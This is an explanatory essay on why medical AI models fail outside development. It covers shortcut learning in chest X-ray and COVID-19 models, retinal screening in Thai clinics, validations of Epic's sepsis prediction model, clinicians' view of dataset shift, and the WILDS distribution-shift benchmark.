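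In the blog post *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose a simple remedy. They acknowledge the computer scientists working on robustness and causal methods, but say that "we don't necessarily have to be this fancy". They want professional bodies to list the groups that are both dangerous to miss and likely to cause errors, and regulators to ask for results on each. The developer of a collapsed-lung detector, for example, would have to report its performance on patients without drains. They admit that there are always more subgroups than anyone can test, and they still want randomised trials for the riskiest systems. But they argue mainly for better test sets, and their argument would hold even if nobody found a more robust way to train a model.

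Finding the groups automatically is harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping images by how the network represented them internally. This worked fairly well for collapsed lungs, where drains were present in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, but it failed to separate the groups in the images of shoulders, arms and hands. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), such methods struggle partly because training pushes networks to discard the irrelevant variation that an auditor would need to see. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses the related problem that hospitals often lack the records needed to define the groups.

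### Reviews of the COVID-19 models

The pandemic disrupted some models already in use, including sepsis alerts, and set off a rush to build new ones. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, began a living review, updated as more models appeared. According to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, the review grew to cover 145 models, and Wynants and colleagues called all 50 that predicted the course of the illness "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic". One was a scoring system for CT scans with an AUC of 0.90, based on 27 patients.

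*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) covers only models that used chest X-rays or CT scans. The team searched for papers from January to early October 2020 and found 2,212. Of these, 415 seemed relevant from their titles and abstracts, 319 remained after a full reading, and 61 passed a check on how well they documented their methods. None of the 61 described a model of potential clinical use. The University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2* page gives the final count as 62 for the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, again with none of clinical use, and says that most of the papers had not been peer reviewed.

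Roberts and colleagues assessed papers and did not run the models on new patients, so their review doesn't show that hundreds of models failed. The largest cut after the initial screening, from 319 papers to 61, removed those that left out too much for anyone to reproduce the work. Among the rejected deep learning papers, 61% didn't adequately explain how the final model was chosen. Roberts and colleagues say that the exclusions were not a judgement on the algorithms, and that they had excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals. They established that none of the adequately documented papers gave a hospital good reason to use its model.

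The faults they found have different causes, and most of them are not distribution shift.

| Fault | Example among the COVID-19 papers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Public images over-represent severe cases, but a clinic most needs to catch early ones | Representative data, external tests, more robust training |
| Diagnosis mixed up with source | 16 papers compared COVID-19 patients with a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five | Take both groups from the same population |
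| Leakage | One paper's "external" test set already contained its training data | Keep training and test data apart |
| Duplicated images | Several public collections probably contain the same image | Trace every image to its origin |
| Poor reporting | Papers omitted the processing of images or the choice of model | Publish the methods and code |

Leakage means information from the test data has reached the model during training. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 70% of new patients but has memorized every image it was trained on. If 30% of the test images are copies of training images, it will score 79% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Its accuracy will drop to 70% in a clinic even if the patients there are exactly like those in the dataset. To a doctor, this drop looks the same as one caused by distribution shift, but a method for handling shift would not prevent it.

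Duplicate images often leaked between training and test sets because researchers merged public collections and released them under new names. Roberts and colleagues call these merged collections "Frankenstein datasets", and describe one whose creators included a collection without realising it was already part of another. A team could then train on one dataset and test on a second that it believed was independent, though both contained the same images.

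In the papers with child patients, a model trained on adults with COVID-19 and small children with other pneumonia may simply learn to tell adults from children. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the images and found that a network could still identify which public collection an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92.

External validation could have caught some of this, but only 13 of the 61 papers reported an external test, and one of those was the paper with leakage. The review therefore provides little evidence of how far the models' performance would have dropped at a new hospital.

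### Testing the shortcuts in COVID-19 models

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did measure the drop. They trained networks in the same way as several published models. The 408 images of COVID-19 came from a public collection gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 images without it came from the NIH, so any feature that distinguished the two collections also distinguished the diagnoses. This is the extreme case of the two-hospital example. With a prevalence of 100% at one source and 0% at the other, a predictor that uses only the source has an AUC of 1.

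DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset, which they expected to be cleaner, from X-rays with and without COVID-19 from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. They report that the AUC fell from 0.992 on internal images to 0.76 on external ones for one dataset, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. The Spanish data had much the same problem as the first dataset, perhaps because the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in a different period.

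DeGrave and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap, so network size did not explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only cases where a radiologist had seen signs in the lungs. They checked this because the external task would have been harder if the Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs.

They also edited the images directly, swapping the left/right markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the patient without the disease, and fell from over 99.9% to about 99% for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never changed the output as much. The marker therefore had a large influence on these images, but the model also used other features.

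A good score at new hospitals would not have ruled out shortcuts either. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If sicker patients everywhere have their X-rays taken from the front, a model can exploit this at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. This is partly an inference, since they did not measure how much of the models' remaining performance at new hospitals came from shortcuts that also work there.

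The results from DeGrave and colleagues are a problem for unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular approach to distribution shift that trains a model to ignore which source an image came from. When the source and the diagnosis coincide, a model that ignores the source must also ignore the diagnosis, so the method can't work. DeGrave and colleagues instead recommend that the people who assemble the data collect and process all images in the same way and use more informative labels. They also recommend checking which features a model relies on.

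*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* gives this advice some support. It tested COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast that would reveal the diagnosis. It found them in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

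Even careful collection at one site doesn't guarantee stable results. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set that had supplied its training data and 0.67 on the other, which covered an overlapping but longer period. This drop of 0.09 is at least as large as those Zech and colleagues found between NIH and Mount Sinai.

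### How later papers used these results

Zech's study became a standard example in machine learning, and the WILDS benchmark cites it in its introduction. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) used it to introduce the idea of a shortcut. In their account, a pneumonia classifier did surprisingly badly at new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example from the metal token. It could then base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate while learning little about the disease.

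The mechanism is right, but this overstates the result. The network that recognised hospitals almost perfectly was separate from the pneumonia model and trained for that purpose. The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, so it had learned something else useful. Some of that could have been another shortcut, such as the department, but it's a stretch to say the model had learned hardly anything about pneumonia. Its score at Indiana was low only compared with an inflated internal score.

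DeGrave and colleagues also overstate Zech's study when they cite it as evidence that models can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays. Zech and colleagues found that markers helped a network identify the hospital, and that pneumonia models exploited differences in prevalence between hospitals. They did not show that a pneumonia model used the markers to exploit those differences, and they stressed that most other parts of the image would have identified the hospital just as well. DeGrave's own editing experiment is better evidence for the claim.

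D'Amour, Heller and a large group of colleagues, mostly at Google, made a different argument in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Their medical imaging evidence came from eye and skin models that they trained repeatedly from different random starting points, so their argument doesn't depend on the chest X-ray studies.

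In Zech's pooled data, a model that recognises the hospital gets a higher held-out score than one that doesn't, so choosing by that score selects the wrong model. In an underspecified process, by contrast, the models score about the same and the developer picks one by luck. DeGrave's results also hint at underspecification. Across repeated training runs, the AUC's standard deviation was 0.006 or less on internal images, but 0.04 or 0.05 on external ones. Each run also divided the data differently, however, so random starting points may explain only part of the variation.

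Writers have stretched the other results too. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of methods for distribution shift, includes hidden stratification and describes it as typically straightforward to find. But Oakden-Rayner needed a radiologist's expertise to find the drains, and automatic grouping failed on one of the datasets. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* links hidden stratification to characteristics of the image signal that clinical records omit. Records may well omit a chest drain, but it is an object that any radiologist can see. *Beyond Metadata* stays closer to the original, saying that hidden stratification explains how a system can do well on average while failing on clinically important groups.

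*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of usable COVID-19 models. That is plausible for the papers that used child patients or mixed their sources, but Roberts and colleagues found so much poor reporting and so little external testing that nobody can say how many of the models relied on shortcuts. In the study by DeGrave and colleagues, AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 on external images, which cut its margin over guessing by about half. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, mistakenly announced that accuracy itself had fallen by half.

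These studies are also weaker evidence of failures in use than they can seem when cited. Zech's pneumonia models were built for the study. DeGrave and colleagues copied the approach of published models. One of those, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave told the Allen School that it was safe to assume clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors had a laboratory test for COVID-19 and hospitals feared liability.

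## Eye screening in Thai clinics and sepsis alerts in US hospitals

The chest X-ray models mostly stayed in research papers, but two other medical systems entered service and disappointed people who worked with them. One, from Google, looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. The other warns of sepsis and comes from Epic Systems, whose software keeps the medical records of more than half of US hospitals. Both became standard examples of AI that does well in development and badly in use, but distribution shift explains only part of what went wrong.

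### Eye photographs in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures away for review. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how this worked before Google's system arrived. Most nurses could tell that a retina looked abnormal, but not how serious the damage was. They emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and typically had an answer one or two weeks later. Some sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually waited days for a reply.

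Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, and Google had reported an accuracy above 90%. The researchers studied its use in 11 clinics. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that they worked with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces. They observed and interviewed nurses and technicians at work, while a separate study measured the system's accuracy. Such observation can reveal problems that an accuracy score leaves out, though it produces few figures. The nurses had hoped to learn from the system, and some wanted its results as proof for doctors who dismissed their readings.

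The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s article about the work of Beede and colleagues. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient whose photograph failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses resented these referrals when they could see no disease in the picture, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs.

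They had reason to be annoyed. Suppose the system refuses 21 of every 100 patients, one patient in ten has disease that needs a specialist, and refusals are unrelated to disease. Then about 19 of the 21 make an unnecessary trip.

Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system sent each photograph to a remote server. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

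The poor photographs are a clear case of distribution shift, specifically what Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift. Unlike the COVID-19 models, which gave confident wrong answers on unfamiliar images, Google's system gave no answer and left the case to a person. That is close to what Amodei and colleagues had asked for in 2016. They had less to offer on what should happen next, which in Thailand was a journey to another clinic. A more robust model might have read the darker photographs, but better lighting might also have solved the problem. The internet connections and the referral rule had nothing to do with the data. Beede and colleagues recommended changes to the clinics as well as to the system.

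The accuracy results came out later in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study led by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, who had also worked on the observational one. It covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. Accuracy can make a screening test look better than it is, since a system that cleared everyone would be 90% accurate if one patient in ten had the condition. The study also doesn't show how many trips were unnecessary, because its referral rate of 31.5% combines patients who had disease with those who had poor eyesight or unreadable photographs. Still, it gives no sign that the model became less accurate outside the laboratory, though a system can be accurate on the photographs it accepts while rejecting too many others.

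### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic released a model that calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, using a weighted combination of items in the patient's record. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

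Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, using records from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had told customers to expect between 0.76 and 0.83. The hospital's system raised an alert at a score of 6 or higher.

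| Michigan, 2018–2019 | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7% of all stays) |
| Sepsis, no alert | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Sepsis, alert | 843 (33% of sepsis cases) |
| Sepsis, alert, and antibiotics not given in time | 183 (7% of sepsis cases) |

About 12% of the alerts were correct, so a doctor would have to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. The last row matters more, because an alert is most useful when doctors haven't already acted. Only one alert in 38 was for a patient with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the model missed were still treated in time. That leaves roughly 870 patients whom doctors treated late, and the model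 flagged about one in five of them. If doctors re-examined a patient every time the score passed 6, to catch sepsis within the next four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 patients for each case.

### Different patients, a different definition, or a bad model

One possible explanation is that Michigan's patients differed from those in the data Epic used to build the model, which were several years old and came from other hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They scored patients at four US health systems with the original model, using the same definition of sepsis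 at each, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

The model's performance clearly depends on the hospital, but some hospitals may have harder cases. Sepsis that begins days into a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis a patient arrives with, and the model might have done badly on the later-onset cases in its own training data too. That would be hidden stratification, as with the untreated collapsed lungs, and anyone who separated the two groups could have found it by testing on a random split of Epic's data.

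Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the 2021 study, preferred another explanation. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he says Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. His team used clinical criteria and did not count late warnings as successes. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought his team's definition was more useful.

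In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much timing matters. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which of the model's scores they counted. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
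|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before a clinician showed suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

For the same model at the same hospital, the AUC runs from above Epic's own range to slightly worse than guessing, depending on the rule used. Epic's figure and Michigan's could therefore both be right without any distribution shift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for published tests of the model. The strictest rule in the table also produces 0.47, so the wide range may not be due to differences between hospitals.

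The scoring method probably exaggerates the contrast. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the period they counted. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours and the others for 86, so counting until discharge gives patients with sepsis more chances of a high score. Stopping the count early removes those extra chances.

The remaining explanation is that the model never worked well. It used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. Its predictions therefore partly reflected what doctors already suspected, a problem Kamran and colleagues call label leakage. As with the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, the treatment reveals the diagnosis, so the model is least useful for patients nobody has treated yet.

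Leakage is also only a partial explanation. Kamran and colleagues trained a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they applied the strictest rule. A patient's record contains little information that early. But the definition and timing of sepsis are enough to explain the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's, and a method for handling distribution shift would have changed neither.

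### Epic's reply and the second version

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Healthcare Innovation, a spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives". The spokesperson cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The spokesperson also said that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would naturally produce false alarms.

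The complaint about the threshold is weak. Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and AUC does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more. The point about deaths is more serious, because a model with a poor AUC could still help if its alerts made staff look at patients sooner. But an association at one health system can't show that the alerts were responsible.

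Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that it began developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital train the model on its own past patients. Local training directly addresses distribution shift by making the training data more like the data the model is used on.

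Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital visits and stays. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed suspicion of sepsis, its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. Early warning was therefore more feasible than the results for version 1 had suggested. But Epic had changed the method, the definition of sepsis and the training data together, and every hospital in the study had trained the model locally, so nobody can tell how much the local training contributed.

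These AUCs are also not comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the newer studies include emergency patients who went home the same day. Most of them were unlikely to have sepsis and were easy to score low. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 on 198,494 visits and stays in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, 68% of which were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Under the definition Epic had trained it on, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall AUC also still varied with the definition of sepsis. For the same patients, it was 0.94 under the definition used for US quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

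Even after local training, the hospitals needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed one of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Even at each hospital's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. Version 2 also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

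### The alert that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts from version 1 of its sepsis alert system. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2021, used this example to introduce doctors to dataset shift. Finlayson and colleagues write that the COVID-19 pandemic had brought in different patients and changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis, which caused the system to raise spurious alerts. Singh, who co-wrote the letter, chaired the committee that decided to turn off the alerts.

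Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients a month with a high fever, and 60 of them (30%) have bacterial sepsis. Then 300 feverish patients with COVID-19 also arrive, of whom 15 have bacterial sepsis. Now 75 of 500 feverish patients (15%) have it, so a patient with a fever is half as likely to have sepsis as before. This is a change in p(y|x), so it isn't covariate shift, and importance weighting would not correct it. It isn't pure prevalence shift either, because patients without sepsis now look different from before.

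The example teaches the idea well, since any doctor can see why a fever meant something else in April 2020. But the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases among pre-pandemic patients in the Michigan validation, which Singh also helped to lead. Finlayson and colleagues do not mention that study, which appeared three weeks before their letter, so a reader could easily conclude that the pandemic had broken a model that worked.

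There is also some doubt about what the pandemic changed. Kamran and colleagues cite research showing that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about as well in COVID-19 patients as in others, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. Their own data ran to December 2020 and gave an AUC of 0.62, almost the same as the 0.63 from before the pandemic, though most of their patients came to the hospital before it began. As in the worked example of prevalence shift, the AUC can stay the same while the alerts become much more of a burden. The hospital had good reason to switch the alerts off, but its decision isn't evidence that the model had become worse at telling patients apart.

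Michigan also seems to have switched the model back on, because Wong and colleagues state that all four of their sites, including Michigan, used version 1 for live alerts until they adopted version 2.

### Finlayson's categories

The letter groups the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, population and setting, and behaviour. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues gives the research behind each example.

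| Category | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its record-keeping software | Check how the new software records each variable, and retrain if necessary |
| Technology | A new edition of the standard disease codes changed the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories by more than 20% | Retrain if staff can't translate the old codes directly |
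| Population and setting | A cataract system was over 98% accurate in a pilot study and under 89% in a trial across several hospitals | Run the model silently at a new site first, then retrain on local data |
| Population and setting | Wider use of statins distorted predictions of heart disease | Retrain on data from after the change in treatment |
| Behaviour | Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight after US Medicare changed its codes and payment groups | Ask administrators about coming changes, and avoid definitions that depend on billing |
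| Behaviour | A melanoma classifier's specificity varied by up to 40% depending on surgical ink marks on the skin | Report changes in practice, and redesign or retrain the model |

The Medicare example applies directly to version 1 of Epic's model, which was trained on sepsis labels taken from billing records. A change in payment rules could change those labels without any change in the patients.

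Finlayson and colleagues want each hospital to have a committee that oversees its AI systems, and an easy way for staff to report problems and learn how they were resolved. They also want doctors to speak up when a prediction conflicts with their own judgement, and to ask whether their practice has recently changed. The committee can then recalibrate the model, retrain it or turn it off. Most of this requires no new machine learning, although the supplement recommends "shift-stable" learning algorithms that ignore a particular site's peculiarities.

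These categories are based on the visible causes of shifts, whereas machine learning researchers classify shifts by what stays the same mathematically. Using visible causes is sensible for clinicians, because a nurse can notice a new scanner but not a change in p(y|x). But the committee can't choose a correction from the category alone, because new software, for example, might change the inputs, the recorded diagnoses or both.

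The supplement also cites the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, but describes it slightly inaccurately. The difference in pneumonia rates that mattered was between the two hospitals that supplied the training data, whereas the supplement describes models that failed at outside hospitals with different rates.

### Monitoring models after release

Sepsis is one of the conditions for which a hospital can eventually check its model's predictions, because software can apply the clinical criteria to old records. Dutta and colleagues calculated version 2's AUC for each week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift, meaning a decline in performance over time. But the test was short, at less than six months, and the period included nothing like a pandemic.

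Alerts can also distort the records used to judge them. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. If a false alarm leads a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs, the hospital's records will show a case of sepsis that the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues recognised this, and found that recorded sepsis was no more common after version 2 arrived. But the hospitals had already been using version 1's alerts, so the earlier rates may have been inflated in the same way.

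Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, as Finlayson and colleagues had suggested for new sites. Wong and colleagues could not do this for both versions at once, because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Hiding the scores gives the cleanest test, and it is therefore easiest to do before a hospital starts relying on the model.

Monitoring a system without waiting for diagnoses is faster but reveals less. The Thai clinics could have counted rejected photographs from the first morning, and that count alone would have exposed the problem. Hospitals can count sepsis alerts just as easily, but a rise in alerts in April 2020 might have meant more sepsis or more false alarms, and someone had to examine the patients to find out which. The output monitors that Roschewitz and colleagues tested on medical images had similar limitations.

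In 2021 Finlayson and colleagues called regulation of medical AI "inconsistent and undeveloped". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since paid more attention to performance after release. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices discussed plans for monitoring them in use. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the devices' performance in practice, including drift, but neither document required hospitals to do any monitoring.

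Almost none of this work is connected to alignment. Finlayson and colleagues, whose funders included the FDA and the National Science Foundation, call their table an "AI safety checklist", by which they mean patient safety. They don't mention alignment or long-term risk, and neither do the evaluations of Epic's model. Sceptics of long-term risk have used that model as an example of the harm that existing AI does. The nearest thing to a link is in the supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter, which cites a 2017 paper on troubleshooting machine learning systems for advice on monitoring. One of that paper's four authors, Eric Horvitz, had written with Dietterich about both software bugs and the loss of human control.

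## The WILDS benchmark, 2020 to 2021

Most machine learning researchers could not work on the eye-screening or sepsis failures directly, because companies owned the models and the patient records were private. They needed a public benchmark, which is a standard set of datasets and scores for comparing methods. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) provided one, with ten datasets, software that loads them and calculates the scores, and a public leaderboard. Most of the 23 authors were at Stanford, but some from elsewhere had helped create the wildlife, wheat and cell datasets.

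Most earlier benchmarks for distribution shift changed the data artificially. Researchers recoloured handwritten digits, trained models on cartoons and tested them on photographs, or added noise to pictures, as Dietterich and Hendrycks had done. Koh and colleagues point to evidence that robustness to such changes does not always carry over to real ones. Models that cope with corrupted images can still do badly on a new collection of photographs, and a method that helps on a standard image dataset can consistently worsen results on satellite images.

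### Data as a mixture of domains

In WILDS, each example has an input x, a correct answer y and a domain d, such as the hospital or camera it came from. Each domain has a fixed distribution P_d. The training distribution mixes the domains with weights q_d, so that p₀ = Σ q_d P_d. The distribution in use mixes them with different weights, so that p* = Σ q*_d P_d. The training algorithm receives each example's domain.

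In domain generalisation, the usual aim is a low average error on new domains. In subpopulation shift, the domains stay the same but their proportions change, and the usual aim is a low error on the domain where the model does worst.

The worst-domain error is useful because it limits the error on every possible mixture of the domains. Suppose a model gets 5%, 10% and 20% of cases wrong in three groups. If the groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training data, its overall error is 6.5%. At a clinic where the shares are 10%, 10% and 80%, the error rises to 17.5%. No mixture can raise it above 20%, provided each group's own distribution stays the same. Domain generalisation offers no such limit, since a new hospital could differ from the old ones in any way. Koh and colleagues therefore chose datasets with several training domains, so that a method has some chance of learning what varies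 between them.

Unlike covariate shift, this setting allows p(y|x), the relation between input and answer, to differ between domains, but it still excludes some causes of failure in hospitals. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that many medical shifts come from changes in this relation, and that past data may not prepare a model for an abrupt change. In April 2020, for example, COVID-19 changed what a fever meant. They also leave out feedback loops, where a model's output affects later data, as sepsis alerts can when they prompt doctors to order antibiotics.

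### The ten datasets

The table gives the scores of models trained in the ordinary way, by minimising the average error on the training examples. Higher is better in every row, but the rows use different measures and cannot be compared with one another.

| Dataset | Task | What the test requires | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
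| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | New laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's test results | New molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Locate heads of wheat | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | The worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
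| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellites | New countries, worse of town and country | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | New reviewers, at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete computer code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Camelyon17 is the only WILDS dataset with a diagnostic task. The others come from conservation, drug discovery, farming, aid, online moderation and software, so the benchmark broadened an argument that had mostly been about hospitals.

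For CivilComments and Amazon, the first score is the model's average and the second is its score, on the same kind of data, for a group or reviewer it handles badly. Some of that difference would appear by chance. Koh and colleagues also tried a similar dataset of Yelp reviews, which they left out. Average accuracy on it was 71.5%, and the 10th-percentile reviewer's was 56.0%. Each reviewer supplied only 25 test reviews, so the 10th percentile would have been 60.1% even if every review had been equally hard. Chance therefore explains about 11 of the 15.5 points.

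### Tumours in tissue from a new hospital

Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 squares of 96 by 96 pixels, cut from 50 digitised slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The slides come from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. A model predicts whether the middle of a square contains any tumour. The answer is yes for half of the squares, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

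Koh and colleagues trained models on three of the hospitals, used a fourth to choose the settings and decide when to stop training, and tested on the fifth. Average accuracy was 93.2% on other squares from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Moving from the training hospitals to the fifth therefore removed more than half of the models' advantage over guessing.

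Some of this drop may not come from the change of hospital. The squares behind the 93.2% came from the same 30 slides as the training data, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model would read a new slide from a familiar hospital. In a more informative experiment, Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The test slides were the same in both cases, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. Full training data from that hospital would probably raise accuracy further.

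The size of the drop also depends on which hospital is used for testing. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital because its images looked the most different. At the fourth, the drop was about 8 points instead of 23. That hospital looks easier than it was, though, because they stopped training when the score there was highest.

The main difference between the hospitals is the colour of the dye that laboratories use to stain tissue. Varying the colours of the training images is a fairly simple remedy, and earlier work had closed the gap this way on a similar dataset made from the same slides. The benchmark's main leaderboard for Camelyon17 bans colour techniques because it is meant to find general methods that would also work when nobody knows what has changed. This restriction is sensible for an experiment, but a hospital would have no reason to follow it.

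### Animals at a new camera

Ecologists leave cameras in the wild that take pictures when they sense heat or movement. The iWildCam dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 such cameras in several countries. A model assigns each photograph to one of 182 classes, including "empty", which covers about a third of the photographs. Koh and colleagues divided the cameras at random, with 243 for training, 32 for choosing settings and 48 for testing.

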